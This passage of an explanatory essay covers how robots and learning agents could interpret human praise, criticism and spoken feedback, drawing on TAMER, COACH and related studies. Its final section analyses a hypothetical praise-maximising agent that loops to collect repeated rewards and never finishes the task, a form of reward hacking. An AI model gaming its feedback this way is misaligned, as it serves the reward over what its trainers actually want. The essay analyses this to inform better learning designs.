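Varied experience helped here too. Hwang and colleagues trained one reward function on four tasks, and the larger cube was blue in two of them. Accuracy on the swapped picking task rose from 54% to 71%. Adding more comparisons of the same kind made little difference to learners of this type.

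The researchers then added the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison. Their method turns the reason into a direction in the space where a neural network represents the robot's runs. It splits each run's representation into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder. Training then pushes the first part to account for the preference and the remainder to predict equal rewards for both runs.

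With two training tasks, accuracy on the swapped picking task was 60% without reasons and 82% with this method. A simpler method that used the reasons as an extra training signal, without restraining the remainder, reached 62%. The method therefore had to both tell the learner that size mattered and stop it from attributing the same preference to colour. In the pink and blue example, "good job, because you got the pink squares" should therefore assign the whole +15 to pink, with **f** = (1, 0), which gives weights of 14.7 and 0.

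Giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach 78%, which suggests that owners may not need to explain every "good job". But a program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and every reason was true, whereas an owner who says "because you were careful" may be rationalising.

If the speaker gives no reason for the praise, a robot can make different assumptions about what they had in mind. Sumers and colleagues suggest in a footnote that teachers might respond to the preferences a learner's behaviour implies, rather than to everything it did. On this assumption, if the robot plainly headed for the pink squares and picked up the blue circle only because it was in the way, "good job" would endorse the preference for pink. To interpret the praise this way, the robot would need a model of how its behaviour looks to a watcher, which the regression does not include.

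*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) makes the blunter assumption that when a person pushes a robot arm to correct it, the push is meant to change a single feature. The robot infers which feature is most likely and changes only that feature's weight. This seems reasonable for a push, which happens at one moment and often has one purpose, but praise at the end of a long run is more likely to cover several features.

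### "Good try" and "good robot"

Psychologists who study praise distinguish *person praise* ("You are brilliant"), *process praise* ("You worked hard on this") and *outcome praise* ("That is a strong argument"). *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) uses these categories to measure how chatbots flatter their users, but they apply equally well to users' praise of chatbots. Two of the researchers sorted 1,909 sentences into the three categories or "not praise". Their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even careful readers often disagree about what is being praised.

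Outcome praise fits the regression best. The speaker approves of what the robot achieved, and the features describe what the robot achieved.

Process praise can be credited correctly only if some features describe *how* the robot acted, such as its speed or its distance from fragile things. In the shape-collecting game, every feature was a kind of object, so none represented effort. The classifier had to give each remark one of three forms, and it would probably have labelled a compliment on effort evaluative and credited the objects. If a learner has just collected nothing but yellow objects, which are bad, and the speaker says "Good try" to be kind about the failure, the remark scores about +13 and gives yellow a weight of about 12.7.

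A speaker who says "good robot" is praising the agent itself, which isn't a feature of any situation or action. A learner that treats the remark as evaluative feedback will credit whatever it was doing at the time. For example, an owner who says "good robot" every morning while passing the charger in the hall would teach the robot that being in the hall is good.

Human listeners respond to this difference in wording. Morris and Zentall (2014), in *High fives motivate*, told 95 children aged five and six stories in which a teacher praised their drawings. Some children heard "You are a good drawer" and others heard "You did a good job drawing". VADER scores the two sentences the same because "good" is the only sentiment word in either. But after a story in which a drawing went wrong, the children who had heard the first sentence were much less willing to keep drawing (0.43 versus 0.85 on a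 scale from 0 to 1).

A third group heard only "Yea", which names no cause. Morris and Zentall cite an earlier study in which two thirds of parents' praise to toddlers was of this kind. When they asked 32 of the children what "Yea" meant, 42% of the answers were that the teacher was happy, 26% "good job" and 23% "good". A robot that has to find a target among the objects on the floor can't interpret the remark as being about the teacher's feelings, as many of these children did.

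A designer could represent general goodwill towards the robot by adding a constant feature that is present in every run. "Good robot" would then change only this feature's weight, and "good job" would be split between goodwill and the objects. If the goodwill weight starts with the same variance of 25, the "good job" from the worked example gives it 9.1, leaving 6.8 for the pink square and 2.3 for the blue circle. The goodwill feature doesn't affect the robot's choices, since it is the same whatever the robot does. However, the robot learns more slowly from praise that was about the objects.

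Evidence from schools also suggests that bare praise conveys little. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies of feedback to learners. Simple reward or punishment improved results by an average of 0.24 standard deviations, corrections by 0.46, and feedback that also helped students manage their own learning by 0.99. These sizes don't carry over to robots, because the effects varied widely between studies and a regression has no motivation for feedback to change. The ranking probably does carry over, because a correction rules out more explanations than "well done" does.

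### When praise isn't a sum

The regression assumes that a speaker adds up the good and bad features of a run and reports the total. Step 3 turns the total into an average, so one pink square and five pink squares should earn the same praise.

This goes badly wrong when one error ruins an otherwise good run. Suppose a robot puts nineteen plates on the table and smashes the twentieth, and its owner responds with a complaint that scores −15. Then **f** = (0.95, 0.05), and the update gives −15.4 to putting plates on the table and −0.8 to smashing them, so the robot learns to stop laying the table.

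A weighted sum can represent the owner's view in principle. If each plate on the table is worth +5, smashing one of twenty has to be worth −395 for the average to be −15. But the robot's prior gives low probability to weights beyond ±10, so it would need a great deal of contrary evidence to learn that weight. With that weight, it would predict a score of −35 for two smashed plates, which is outside the scale, while the owner may feel that the first had already ruined dinner.

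*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) points to the *peak-end rule*, a finding from psychology that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending, rather than by the sum of its moments. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) tried to reduce this bias by showing people short clips side by side on an endless loop, so that they could watch every part repeatedly. Someone who comments on a robot in a kitchen sees the run only once and can't rewatch it.

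One alternative is to avoid dividing the rating among features. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) asks people for one of several grades and treats the rating as a function of the whole trajectory. This allows a single error to be fatal and the best action to depend on what has already happened. For example, a robot that has smashed a plate might do best to stop and fetch a broom. However, without adding up the values of features, we lose a simple way to use praise for one run to predict the value of another with the same features in different proportions.

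Expectations cause a different failure. Vennemeyer and colleagues model how much praise a person deserves as

$$W = \alpha \cdot \text{logistic}\big(\beta_0 + \beta\,(V - E)\big)$$

where *V* is the quality of the contribution, *E* is the quality one would expect from that person, and the logistic function squeezes the result between 0 and 1. A five-year-old who solves an easy sum deserves strong praise, and an engineer who solves it deserves almost none. The formula describes what observers consider fitting, so actual speakers may not follow it. But if robot owners do something similar, their praise will fade as the robot improves, much as Cobot's trainers gave less feedback once it behaved as they liked.

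Suppose the robot again collects three pink squares and a blue circle, but its teacher now expects this and makes a lukewarm remark worth +5. The weight for pink squares drops from 17.4 to 11.8 and the weight for blue circles from 5.8 to 3.9, although the teacher likes pink squares just as much as before. A feature that the robot discovered early, when the teacher was more enthusiastic, can therefore get a higher weight than an equally good one discovered later. Comparing each score with the teacher's recent average would partly correct for this if expectations rise steadily.

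The logistic function also levels off, so an excellent run can receive almost the same praise as a good one. This is how the blue circle gained credit when an all-pink run received only another "good job".

### Letting a language model pick the target

A language model has background knowledge that the regression lacks, so given a description of the run, it might infer that the speaker of "good job" was pleased about the three pink squares and had ignored the blue circle. The simplest way to use this inference is to replace the counts in **f** with the feature the model selects and leave the rest of the update unchanged. If the inference is wrong, though, the robot becomes confidently wrong about one feature, whereas the counts would have spread the error over several.

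Abi Nader and colleagues change more of the update. In QuickLAP, where the language model proposes a separate shift for each weight, the change in the weight of feature *i* is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\Delta w_i = \frac{v_i}{v_i + s_i}\,\big(\mu_i + s_i\, d_i\big)$$

Here μ*ᵢ* is the proposed shift, and *dᵢ* is how much the person's physical correction changed the feature. *vᵢ* is large for features the model marked as targets and tiny for the rest, while *sᵢ* shrinks as the model's confidence grows. If the model is confident about a marked feature, the fraction is close to 1 and the robot adopts the proposed shift almost unchanged.

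The formula treats each feature separately. In the pink and blue example, "Blue circles are bad" would lower the blue weight and leave the pink weight unchanged. This avoids raising the pink weight too much when the earlier praise had nothing to do with blue, but it misses a valid inference when the teacher had considered both.

Picking the right target accounted for only part of the benefit in tests by Abi Nader and colleagues. In one version, the language model only marked the relevant features, and the physical correction determined the rest of the update. In the full method, the model also estimated direction and size. In the robot-arm simulation, marking the features barely reduced the error in the learned weights, from 0.102 to 0.100, while the full method reduced it to 0.044. In a driving scene with a cone and a puddle, marking the features roughly halved the error, from 0.594 to 0.303,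 and the full method reduced it to 0.076.

Some of the test phrases were as vague as bare criticism. "Be careful" doesn't mention a feature, so the model had to infer from the situation which one the speaker meant. It could do this because its prompt listed how the driver's steering had changed each feature, and it performed worse when the researchers left this information out. People usually say "good job" without steering, so the model has only the robot's behaviour to go on.

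In one study, 15 non-expert drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the system's features. The system then relied more on their steering. A robot that receives only verbal feedback needs another way to handle comments about something outside its feature set.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that uses spoken corrections to revise its list of features and demonstrations to set their weights. If someone complained that it carried a duster too close to the glasses, such a robot would add "distance to glasses" to **f** before updating anything. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses no fixed list. People compare two runs on an aspect that they name themselves, and a single reward model takes that name as part of its input. The same network scores a run for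 gentleness or any other quality that someone puts into words, so there is no separate "gentleness" weight to update. This allows process praise to be credited to a specific quality, provided that the speaker says what the praise is for.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) drops the weights as well. Its system is for people with paralysis who use assistive robots. A user watches the robot carry out a task and then comments freely. A language model links the comments to phases of the task, such as picking up a plate, and to settings, such as low, medium or high speed, then writes explicit rules for the robot. Users can easily check these rules, unlike a weight of 17.4. But the robot can learn only what its settings allow, and it has no numbers for trading one preference off against another.

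For chatbots, the equivalent of a feature can be a passage of text. *Text2Grad* (2025) trains a reward model that writes a critique of an answer and then marks passages as positive or negative. The marks become rewards for those passages, so a good explanation doesn't lose credit because of a wrong date two sentences later. This works when praise or blame applies to specific passages, but a user who finds an answer too long, or its tone condescending, may not be objecting to any one passage.

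## Which moment does a remark refer to, and how does speech differ from a button press?

In the pink and blue example, the teacher commented after the robot had finished a run. Most robots don't pause for feedback. Suppose the household robot crosses the hall, brushes past a vase and turns towards the kitchen, all within two seconds, and its owner says "no" partway through. The robot has to work out which of the three movements the owner meant before it can attribute the criticism to any feature.

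TAMER includes a method for working out which moment feedback refers to. Later systems have reused this method, but several of its assumptions fail when the trainer speaks instead of pressing a key.

### How TAMER learns from approval

Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has an approval function H(s,a), which says how strongly the trainer would approve of action *a* in situation *s*. Nobody can look inside H, so the agent learns an estimate of it, written Ĥ. It receives no other reward. At every time step, the agent does the following:

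1. It checks whether the trainer has sent a signal *h* since the last step.
2. If *h* isn't zero, it calculates the error, *h* − Ĥ(s,a), for its last action and adjusts the estimate to make the error smaller. If the trainer gave no signal, it changes nothing.
3. It observes the new situation.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted approval:

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s,a)$$

Suppose the household robot predicts an approval of 0.2 for charging in the kitchen and 0.1 for charging in the living room. It goes to the kitchen, and its owner presses the minus key, which sends −1, so the error is −1.2. If the robot corrects a quarter of each error, its estimate for the kitchen falls by 0.3 to −0.1, and next time it tries the living room.

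Most learning programs need to try some actions at random, but Knox and Stone found that TAMER usually doesn't, because a good trainer criticises a bad action until the agent predicts more approval for another one. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action. The agent can also behave correctly without predicting the trainer's approval exactly, as long as it ranks the actions in the right order.

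In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent adds up the rewards it expects in the future, usually giving distant ones less weight. It has to look ahead because a good early move may earn nothing until the end of the task. A TAMER agent considers only the approval it expects for its next action. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already weighed the action's long-term effects. When the robot turns left in the hall, its owner can see that left leads to the living room and approve immediately. That approval takes the turn's consequences into account, so the agent can treat it as a label for the turn. The agent then learns to predict labels from examples, which is much easier than working out which earlier actions led to a late reward.

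The argument is convincing when the trainer can foresee the consequences. An owner who doesn't know that the living-room socket is dead will approve of the wrong turn. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for later work. The trainer also has to judge what the robot does at each corner and can't simply reward it for arriving, an extra burden that Knox, Stone and Breazeal acknowledge in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*.

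In 2009, TAMER agents learned Tetris quickly, clearing an average of 66 lines by their third game. The nearest comparable method that Knox and Stone found cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other kinds of program eventually did far better. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing useful in the first 500. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The trainers had also practised on two earlier agents, so the three games don't include all of the human effort.

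The experiment in Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, compared TAMER agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard trial-and-error algorithm. The TAMER agents beat the version tuned for quick learning throughout the twenty attempts. They beat the version tuned for longer learning for the first five attempts and roughly matched it afterwards. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the second version. The four trainers without a computing background did at least as well as the other fifteen, which supports the claim that ordinary people can use the method.

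### Sharing one signal among several moments

The Tetris agents acted less than once a second, so trainers could judge each placement separately. The simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to respond to one action before the next. For tasks like this, TAMER spreads each signal over recent actions.

Knox and Stone assume that the trainer is reacting to a single action, and they describe the trainer's possible delays with a probability distribution *f*. The credit for a time step is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

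$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here step *i* began *tᵢ* seconds before the signal and ended *tᵢ*₋₁ seconds before it. The integral is the area under the delay curve between those two times. The curve is zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, because people can't respond that quickly.

Suppose the robot's steps last 0.5 seconds and every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The owner starts saying "good" at 2.0 seconds, so the praised action happened between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds. Half of that period falls in the step from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds and half in the step from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds, so each step gets half the credit. If the robot was turning left in the earlier step and speeding up in the later one, both actions get credit, although the owner may have cared only about the turn.

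How the agent uses this credit depends on the version of TAMER. In the 2009 version, the agent adjusts its model until the credit-weighted average of its predictions for the two steps matches the signal. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. This network instead learns to predict the full signal for each step separately, and errors count for more on steps with more credit.

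The newer rule is worse than the 2009 rule at recognizing when an action didn't earn the praise that came after it. Suppose speeding up deserves no approval but often follows a left turn that the owner praises. With enough varied examples, an agent using the 2009 rule can work out that the turn explains all the praise. An agent using the newer rule would keep predicting some approval for speeding up, because its estimate settles near the average of the signals that followed that action. The newer agent still played Atari Bowling better than people did after 15 minutes of human feedback, while several earlier deep-learning programs had trained for days and scored between 35 and 70 out of 270.

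Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, replaced the distribution with a single fixed delay. Their trainers rated continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale, and the program matched each rating to what had been on the screen that much earlier. The table shows how much the assumed delays vary.

| System and task | Signal | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Mountain Car | Key press | 0.2 to 0.6 s, all equally likely |
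| TAMER, the robot Nexi | Button on a remote control | 0.2 to 0.8 s, all equally likely |
| Deep TAMER, bowling | Positive or negative signal | 0.2 to 4 s, all equally likely |
| GUIDE, bowling | Mouse position | 2 s |
| GUIDE, searching a maze | Mouse position | 1 s |
| Knierim and colleagues' TAMER, grid game | Spoken "yes" or "no" | Usually under 1 s, with a tail of longer delays |

Some of the variation is reasonable, since it takes longer to judge a bowling throw than a step in a maze. But the two bowling systems make quite different assumptions about the same kind of game. If each step lasted half a second, Deep TAMER's range would spread one signal over about eight steps. Zhang and colleagues chose their delays after trying the tasks themselves, and a single value can't suit all 50 of their trainers. In hide-and-seek, people with faster reflexes tended to train better agents, perhaps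 because their ratings lined up better with the actions they judged.

A physical robot adds its own delay. Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels, took a moment to change direction after choosing a new action. The trainer was still watching the old movement then, so the robot could credit the reward to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, so that the trainer had time to see and judge each one. Nexi eventually learned five behaviours, such as approaching an object or keeping a conversational distance from it. One of the researchers did all the training, so it is unclear how well a newcomer would cope with the lag.

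### What changes when the trainer talks

In the Atari recordings by Knierim and colleagues, even "yes" and "no" lasted between 0.61 and 0.76 seconds on average, depending on the game. These averages are longer than the 0.6-second range of delays in the worked example.

Credit therefore depends on whether the system times a remark from its start or its end. Suppose the owner's "good" lasts 0.7 seconds and the speech recogniser reports it when the word ends, at 2.7 seconds. The same delay range now covers the period from 1.9 to 2.5 seconds. The step from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds gets a sixth of the credit, the left turn gets none, and the other five sixths go to a step that hadn't begun when the owner started to speak. With a two-second sentence, all the credit would go to things the robot did while the owner was talking.

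Speech recognisers can report when each word began, so this error is avoidable. Timing a whole remark from its start works for "good", but not for "Nice, nice, no!", where the speaker changes their mind as the vase starts to tip. Timing each evaluative word separately fixes that case but is too late for "That turn was good", because the speaker decides what to praise well before saying "good". Choosing words probably also takes longer than choosing between two keys. Knierim and colleagues did not measure their speakers' delays for their spoken version of TAMER, and instead used a delay curve that Knox and Stone had proposed for TAMER in general. Their game moved only every 1.25 seconds, so this probably did little harm there.

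People also speak before the robot has finished. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) let people talk freely to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. The paper divides what people said into *direction* (before an action), *guidance* (while the robot shows what it is about to do) and *feedback* (after the action is complete). TAMER's delay curve handles only feedback, because it gives no credit to anything that happens after the signal.

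How much damage this does depends on what the dinosaur's program counts as an action. If each small movement is an action, "no!" during a reach for the wrong building correctly discourages that reach. But if "knock down the red building" is one action that starts on contact, the program applies the same "no!" to the dinosaur's previous action.

Not everyone gives feedback early. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), people waited for a robot to become steady before giving feedback. Some were also controlling the robot with muscle signals, which may have left them less attention to comment while it moved. A delay curve measured in one situation may therefore be wrong in another, even for the same person.

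### Using approval to steer

People also tend to comment on the future when they give feedback without speaking. Thomaz and Breazeal observed this in a computer game in which 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The trainers sent rewards between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback and said that trainers couldn't tell Sophie what to do.

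Many people still used rewards to guide what Sophie did next. For eight people, fewer than half of the object-specific rewards concerned the object Sophie had used last. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray on a shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Leaving an empty bowl on the shelf achieves nothing, so the reward could only mean "use this next". Sophie's learning algorithm ignored which object a trainer had clicked on and treated every reward as approval of the whole situation. Someone who meant "pick up the bowl" was therefore rewarding Sophie for standing in front of it. Many trainers noticed that clicking on objects made no difference and stopped doing it.

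*Asymmetric interpretations of positive and negative human feedback* reports, from experiments with a robot and a computer game, that negative feedback is about both what has happened and what the learner should do next. If the owner says "no" as the robot leaves the hall, this may mean that leaving was a mistake, that the robot should come back, or both.

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) proposes a solution in which the robot, Nexi, names its next action while still carrying out the current one. The trainer has four buttons, two for judging the current action and two for judging the announced one, and TAMER keeps a separate record of recent steps for each pair. The robot can then learn that an action is bad without having to do it, which matters most when the action is dangerous, such as driving off a kerb. The researchers planned to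 replace the buttons with speech and use tone of voice to tell the two kinds of feedback apart. That would be difficult, because a trainer might say "no!" in the same sharp tone when a vase is about to fall and when it has just fallen.

The words of a remark can be better evidence than its timing of which moment it refers to. "That was wrong" refers to the past, "don't" usually concerns something that hasn't happened yet, and "not that one" refers to whatever the robot is reaching for. A button press gives no such clues. So although the delay between an event and the feedback is harder to estimate for speech, the words sometimes make an estimate unnecessary.

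### Too much encouragement

Sophie's trainers also leaned towards praise, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of the total on average. They did so even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was mostly getting things wrong, so they weren't just responding to good behaviour. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that people may have wanted to motivate the robot, or may have stopped criticising it because it didn't visibly react to criticism.

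Other evidence supports this. In the grid game, Knierim and colleagues found that five of 14 teachers said "yes" significantly more often than "no", and none did the reverse. The public broadcaster BTPM (2012) reported on DeeChee, a robot that learned its first words from conversations with ordinary people. Some talkative participants praised it whatever it did, which skewed its learning.

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, asked 14 people to press "p" for positive or "n" for negative while watching recordings of a robot arm, half of which showed failures. People still gave 1.71 positive signals for every negative one on average, and 2.65 when the robot had a cuter face. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but people gave more positive than negative signals with both.

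TAMER relies on criticism to explore, so too much praise undermines its exploration. In the charging example, suppose the owner dislikes the kitchen but presses the plus key to be encouraging. The error is +0.8, and the estimate for the kitchen rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The living room is still at 0.1, so the robot keeps choosing the kitchen. Eggers and colleagues propose randomly turning some of the praise into criticism when a trainer seems too generous. But their program needs the task's true reward to tell whether a trainer is too generous, and TAMER is meant for tasks where nobody has written one.

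Subtracting the trainer's average signal would be simpler. If 70% of signals are +1 and 30% are −1, the average is 0.4, so praise would count as 0.6 and criticism as −1.4. This gives the rarer criticism more weight, but it doesn't help a robot whose trainer never criticises. It also penalises success, because a robot that received only praise for a week would start to treat praise as zero.

### Remarks about this morning

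A spoken remark can also cover much more than the last few seconds. If the owner says "You've been great today" at bedtime, TAMER would credit whatever the robot was doing just before, such as standing in the hall. The assumption that each signal concerns one action is wrong here, whatever delay curve is used. "You shouldn't have charged in the kitchen this morning" concerns a single action, but from twelve hours earlier.

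In some settings, there is little doubt about which moment a remark refers to. In the study by Sumers and colleagues, teachers typed their comments between rounds, so the round just finished was the obvious subject. Chatbots also take turns with their users, although a user can still complain about an answer from five messages ago. A robot could make the subject just as clear by stopping to ask how it did, but this would interrupt its work and its owner.

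Otherwise, a designer can treat the delay curve as a first guess and adjust it to fit the words. The credit for each moment would be proportional to the probability of that delay multiplied by how well the remark fits what the robot was doing then. In the worked example, timing alone divides the credit equally between turning left and speeding up. If the owner says "good turn", and those words are nine times as likely after a turn as after speeding up, the split becomes 90% to 10%. For "this morning", the system would have to replace the delay curve with one covering the morning. It would also need a record of what the robot did then, which TAMER doesn't keep because it discards steps once they are too old to receive credit.

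### Buttons and remarks compared

| | Button press | Spoken or written remark |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The designer fixes the value, such as +1 or −1 | A program has to estimate the value from words or tone |
| Timing | The signal is instant, after a short reaction time | The remark takes time, and may come early or hours late |
| Scope | Recent behaviour | One action, a whole day or a named event |
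| Ambiguity | Approval or disapproval is clear, but its target isn't | Both may be unclear, though the words can name the target |
| Effort | Easy to repeat, but the trainer needs a device and has to learn it | Needs no special device, but is slow to repeat |
| Beyond polarity | Nothing, unless the designer adds controls | Reasons, corrections, features and tone |

The case for buttons is strongest in fast tasks such as Mountain Car, where one spoken "good" lasts as long as four or five actions. A press also can't be sarcastic, and the system can't mishear it. Someone can press a key hundreds of times in a session, but saying "good" that often would tire the speaker and anyone nearby. Knox and colleagues point out in their work with Nexi that a system that needs only a plus or a minus could also work for people who control devices through muscle or brain signals.

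Buttons take some learning, however. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) says that people without training may need considerable time to understand an interface and what each control means. Zhang and colleagues add that finding the right key distracts trainers, and that three options (good, neutral and bad) can't express anything in between. Their mouse scale addresses both problems. Agents trained with it had success rates up to 40 percentage points higher than agents trained using an improved Deep TAMER with ordinary buttons. But their method, GUIDE, also used the game's own reward, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the scale.

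Designers can give buttons some of the expressiveness of speech, as the clickable objects in Sophie's kitchen and Nexi's four buttons show. But each addition makes the interface harder to learn, and the interface can still express only what the designer thought of in advance, which would not include "you were too close to the glasses".

Few studies directly compare spoken and button feedback on the same task. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) offers a partial substitute. All its trainers taught a TAMER agent with key presses, and some were also told to use facial expressions. Those trainers pressed keys about as often as the others, so the extra channel didn't replace the first, at least when people could use both at once.

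*Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) had people train one agent with spoken praise and criticism and another with the spoken words "up", "down", "left" and "right". Both agents were trained by speech, so the experiment compares judging with instructing and can't show whether speaking works better than pressing a button.

A fair test would have the same people give feedback to the same learner on the same task under three conditions: two keys, two spoken words, and unrestricted speech. Comparing the keys with the two words would show how much learning suffers from slower timing and recognition errors. Comparing the two words with unrestricted speech would show how much the learner gains from the rest of the sentence.

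## Is praise a reward to maximise or a message about what is right?

A household robot turns left towards the living room, and its owner says "good". Suppose the robot correctly links the praise to the turn and scores the praise at +13. It must still interpret that score. The praise could be a reward to collect, in which case the robot should look for ways to get more of it. It could also be a sign that turning left was correct, or only that it was better than what the robot usually does.

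If a robot chooses just once between two sockets, all three readings lead it to pick the one that earned praise. They lead to different behaviour in tasks with several steps, where a robot can go back and earn the same praise again.

### Three formulas for the same "good"

In the *reward reading*, the robot treats the owner's feedback *f* as the quantity to maximise. The value Q of an action is the feedback it earns now plus the feedback the robot can expect afterwards if it behaves as profitably as possible:

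$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_{\pi}\, E\big[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\big]$$

The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, says how much later praise counts. At 0.9, praise three steps away is worth 73% of praise now. The robot always picks the action with the highest Q. This is standard reinforcement learning with the owner's remarks in place of the engineer's reward. (TAMER never adds up future approval in this way.)

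In the *correctness reading*, the owner has a target policy π* in mind, and each remark is evidence about what it is. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, express this as Bayesian inference over every policy the teacher might be trying to teach:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

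Here *h* is the history of situations, actions and feedback. The last factor is the probability of getting feedback *fᵢ* if π* were the target. Ho and colleagues assume that positive feedback is more likely after an action that matches the target and negative feedback is more likely after one that doesn't. With their settings, feedback of size *f* multiplies the odds that the action was correct by e²ᶠ. Praise counts as 0.5, so one "good dog" raises the learner's confidence that the action was correct from 50% to 73%. A treat counts as 1 and raises it from 50% to 88%. Feedback of zero leaves the odds unchanged.

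In the *advantage reading*, praise compares an action with the learner's current habits. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, model it with the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Qπ is the long-term value of taking action *a* now and then behaving as usual, and Vπ is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Both add up what the trainer cares about, not the praise itself. (Knierim and colleagues compared each move with the best one available, not with the learner's own average.)

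Suppose the owner values charging in the living room at 5, in the hallway at 1 and in the kitchen at −5. If the robot nearly always uses the kitchen, charging in the hallway has an advantage of about +6 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always uses the living room, charging in the hallway has an advantage of about −4 and deserves criticism. Praise for the living room also fades as the robot learns. The living room's advantage is 9 when the robot charges there 10% of the time and in the kitchen otherwise, and it falls to 1 when the robot charges there 90% of the time.

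MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that changes the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The numbers θ determine how likely the robot is to take each action, α sets the speed of learning, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which changing θ makes the action just taken more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the other way. If a robot choosing between two sockets picks the one in the living room 20% of the time, one "good" with *f* and α both equal to 1 raises this to 55%. If it already picks that socket 90% of the time, the same "good" raises this to 92%.

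| What happens | Reward reading | Correctness reading | Advantage reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same step earns praise again | There is more to collect | The robot is surer that the step is right | The step becomes more likely |
| Praise gets weaker as the robot improves | The step is worth less than before | The robot's certainty grows more slowly | This is what the robot should expect |
| Praise stops altogether | The step eventually loses its value | The robot keeps its belief | The robot keeps its habit |

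The last row is the basis of an argument by Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) in *Social is special*. In their example, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them after graduation, when nobody praises them any more. A learner that wrote clearly only to get praise would be expected to stop, just as an animal stops visiting a place that no longer has food. People who praise a child or a colleague usually hope the behaviour will continue after the praise ends, and robot owners presumably do too.

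### Why a dog that collects praise walks in circles

To separate the readings, Ho and colleagues used a task on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a house in the top right. It should follow the path, which goes two steps up the left side and two steps right along the top. The other four tiles are garden. The last step takes the dog into the house and ends the day.

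Suppose the owner gives +1 for every correct step, including any step out of the garden, and −1 for every wrong one. With γ at 0.9, walking straight home earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, and then nothing more. The dog could instead walk up, up and right, then down through two garden tiles and left to where it began. Each lap brings four rewards and two punishments, and walking laps for ever is worth 4.09. A shorter loop that crosses only one garden tile is worth 5.76. A dog that maximises praise will therefore circle and never enter the house, although the owner has judged every step correctly.

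In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described *positive reward cycles*, which are sequences of actions that bring the learner back to where it started with a net gain. These cycles are easy to miss because they give value to wrong actions. *Social is special* gives the example of a pigeon that gets food for each step towards a button. Walking away from the button becomes worthwhile because the pigeon can then approach it again for more food.

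An owner can break the cycle by increasing the reward for entering the house, but the reward has to be large. On the tile next to the house, the dog in this example compares entering with another round of the short loop, so the reward for entering has to be more than 4.2 times the praise for a step. For a more patient dog, with γ at 0.99, it has to be 49 times as much. The owner can also break the cycle without such a large reward, either by no longer rewarding the steps along the way or by penalising a step back as much as a step forward was rewarded. Each remedy requires the owner to plan the whole pattern of feedback in advance instead of reacting to what the dog has just done.

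A dog that takes praise to mean its action was correct doesn't have this problem. It infers that "up" is correct on the first and second tiles and "right" is correct on the third, then takes those actions and reaches the house. It has no reason to go back for a second "good dog", which would only confirm what it already believes.

### What teachers actually reward

In Experiment 1a, Ho and colleagues showed 39 online participants 24 short clips, one for each possible move on the grid. Each clip showed a different dog, so nobody was responding to a particular dog's history. Participants gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (+1).

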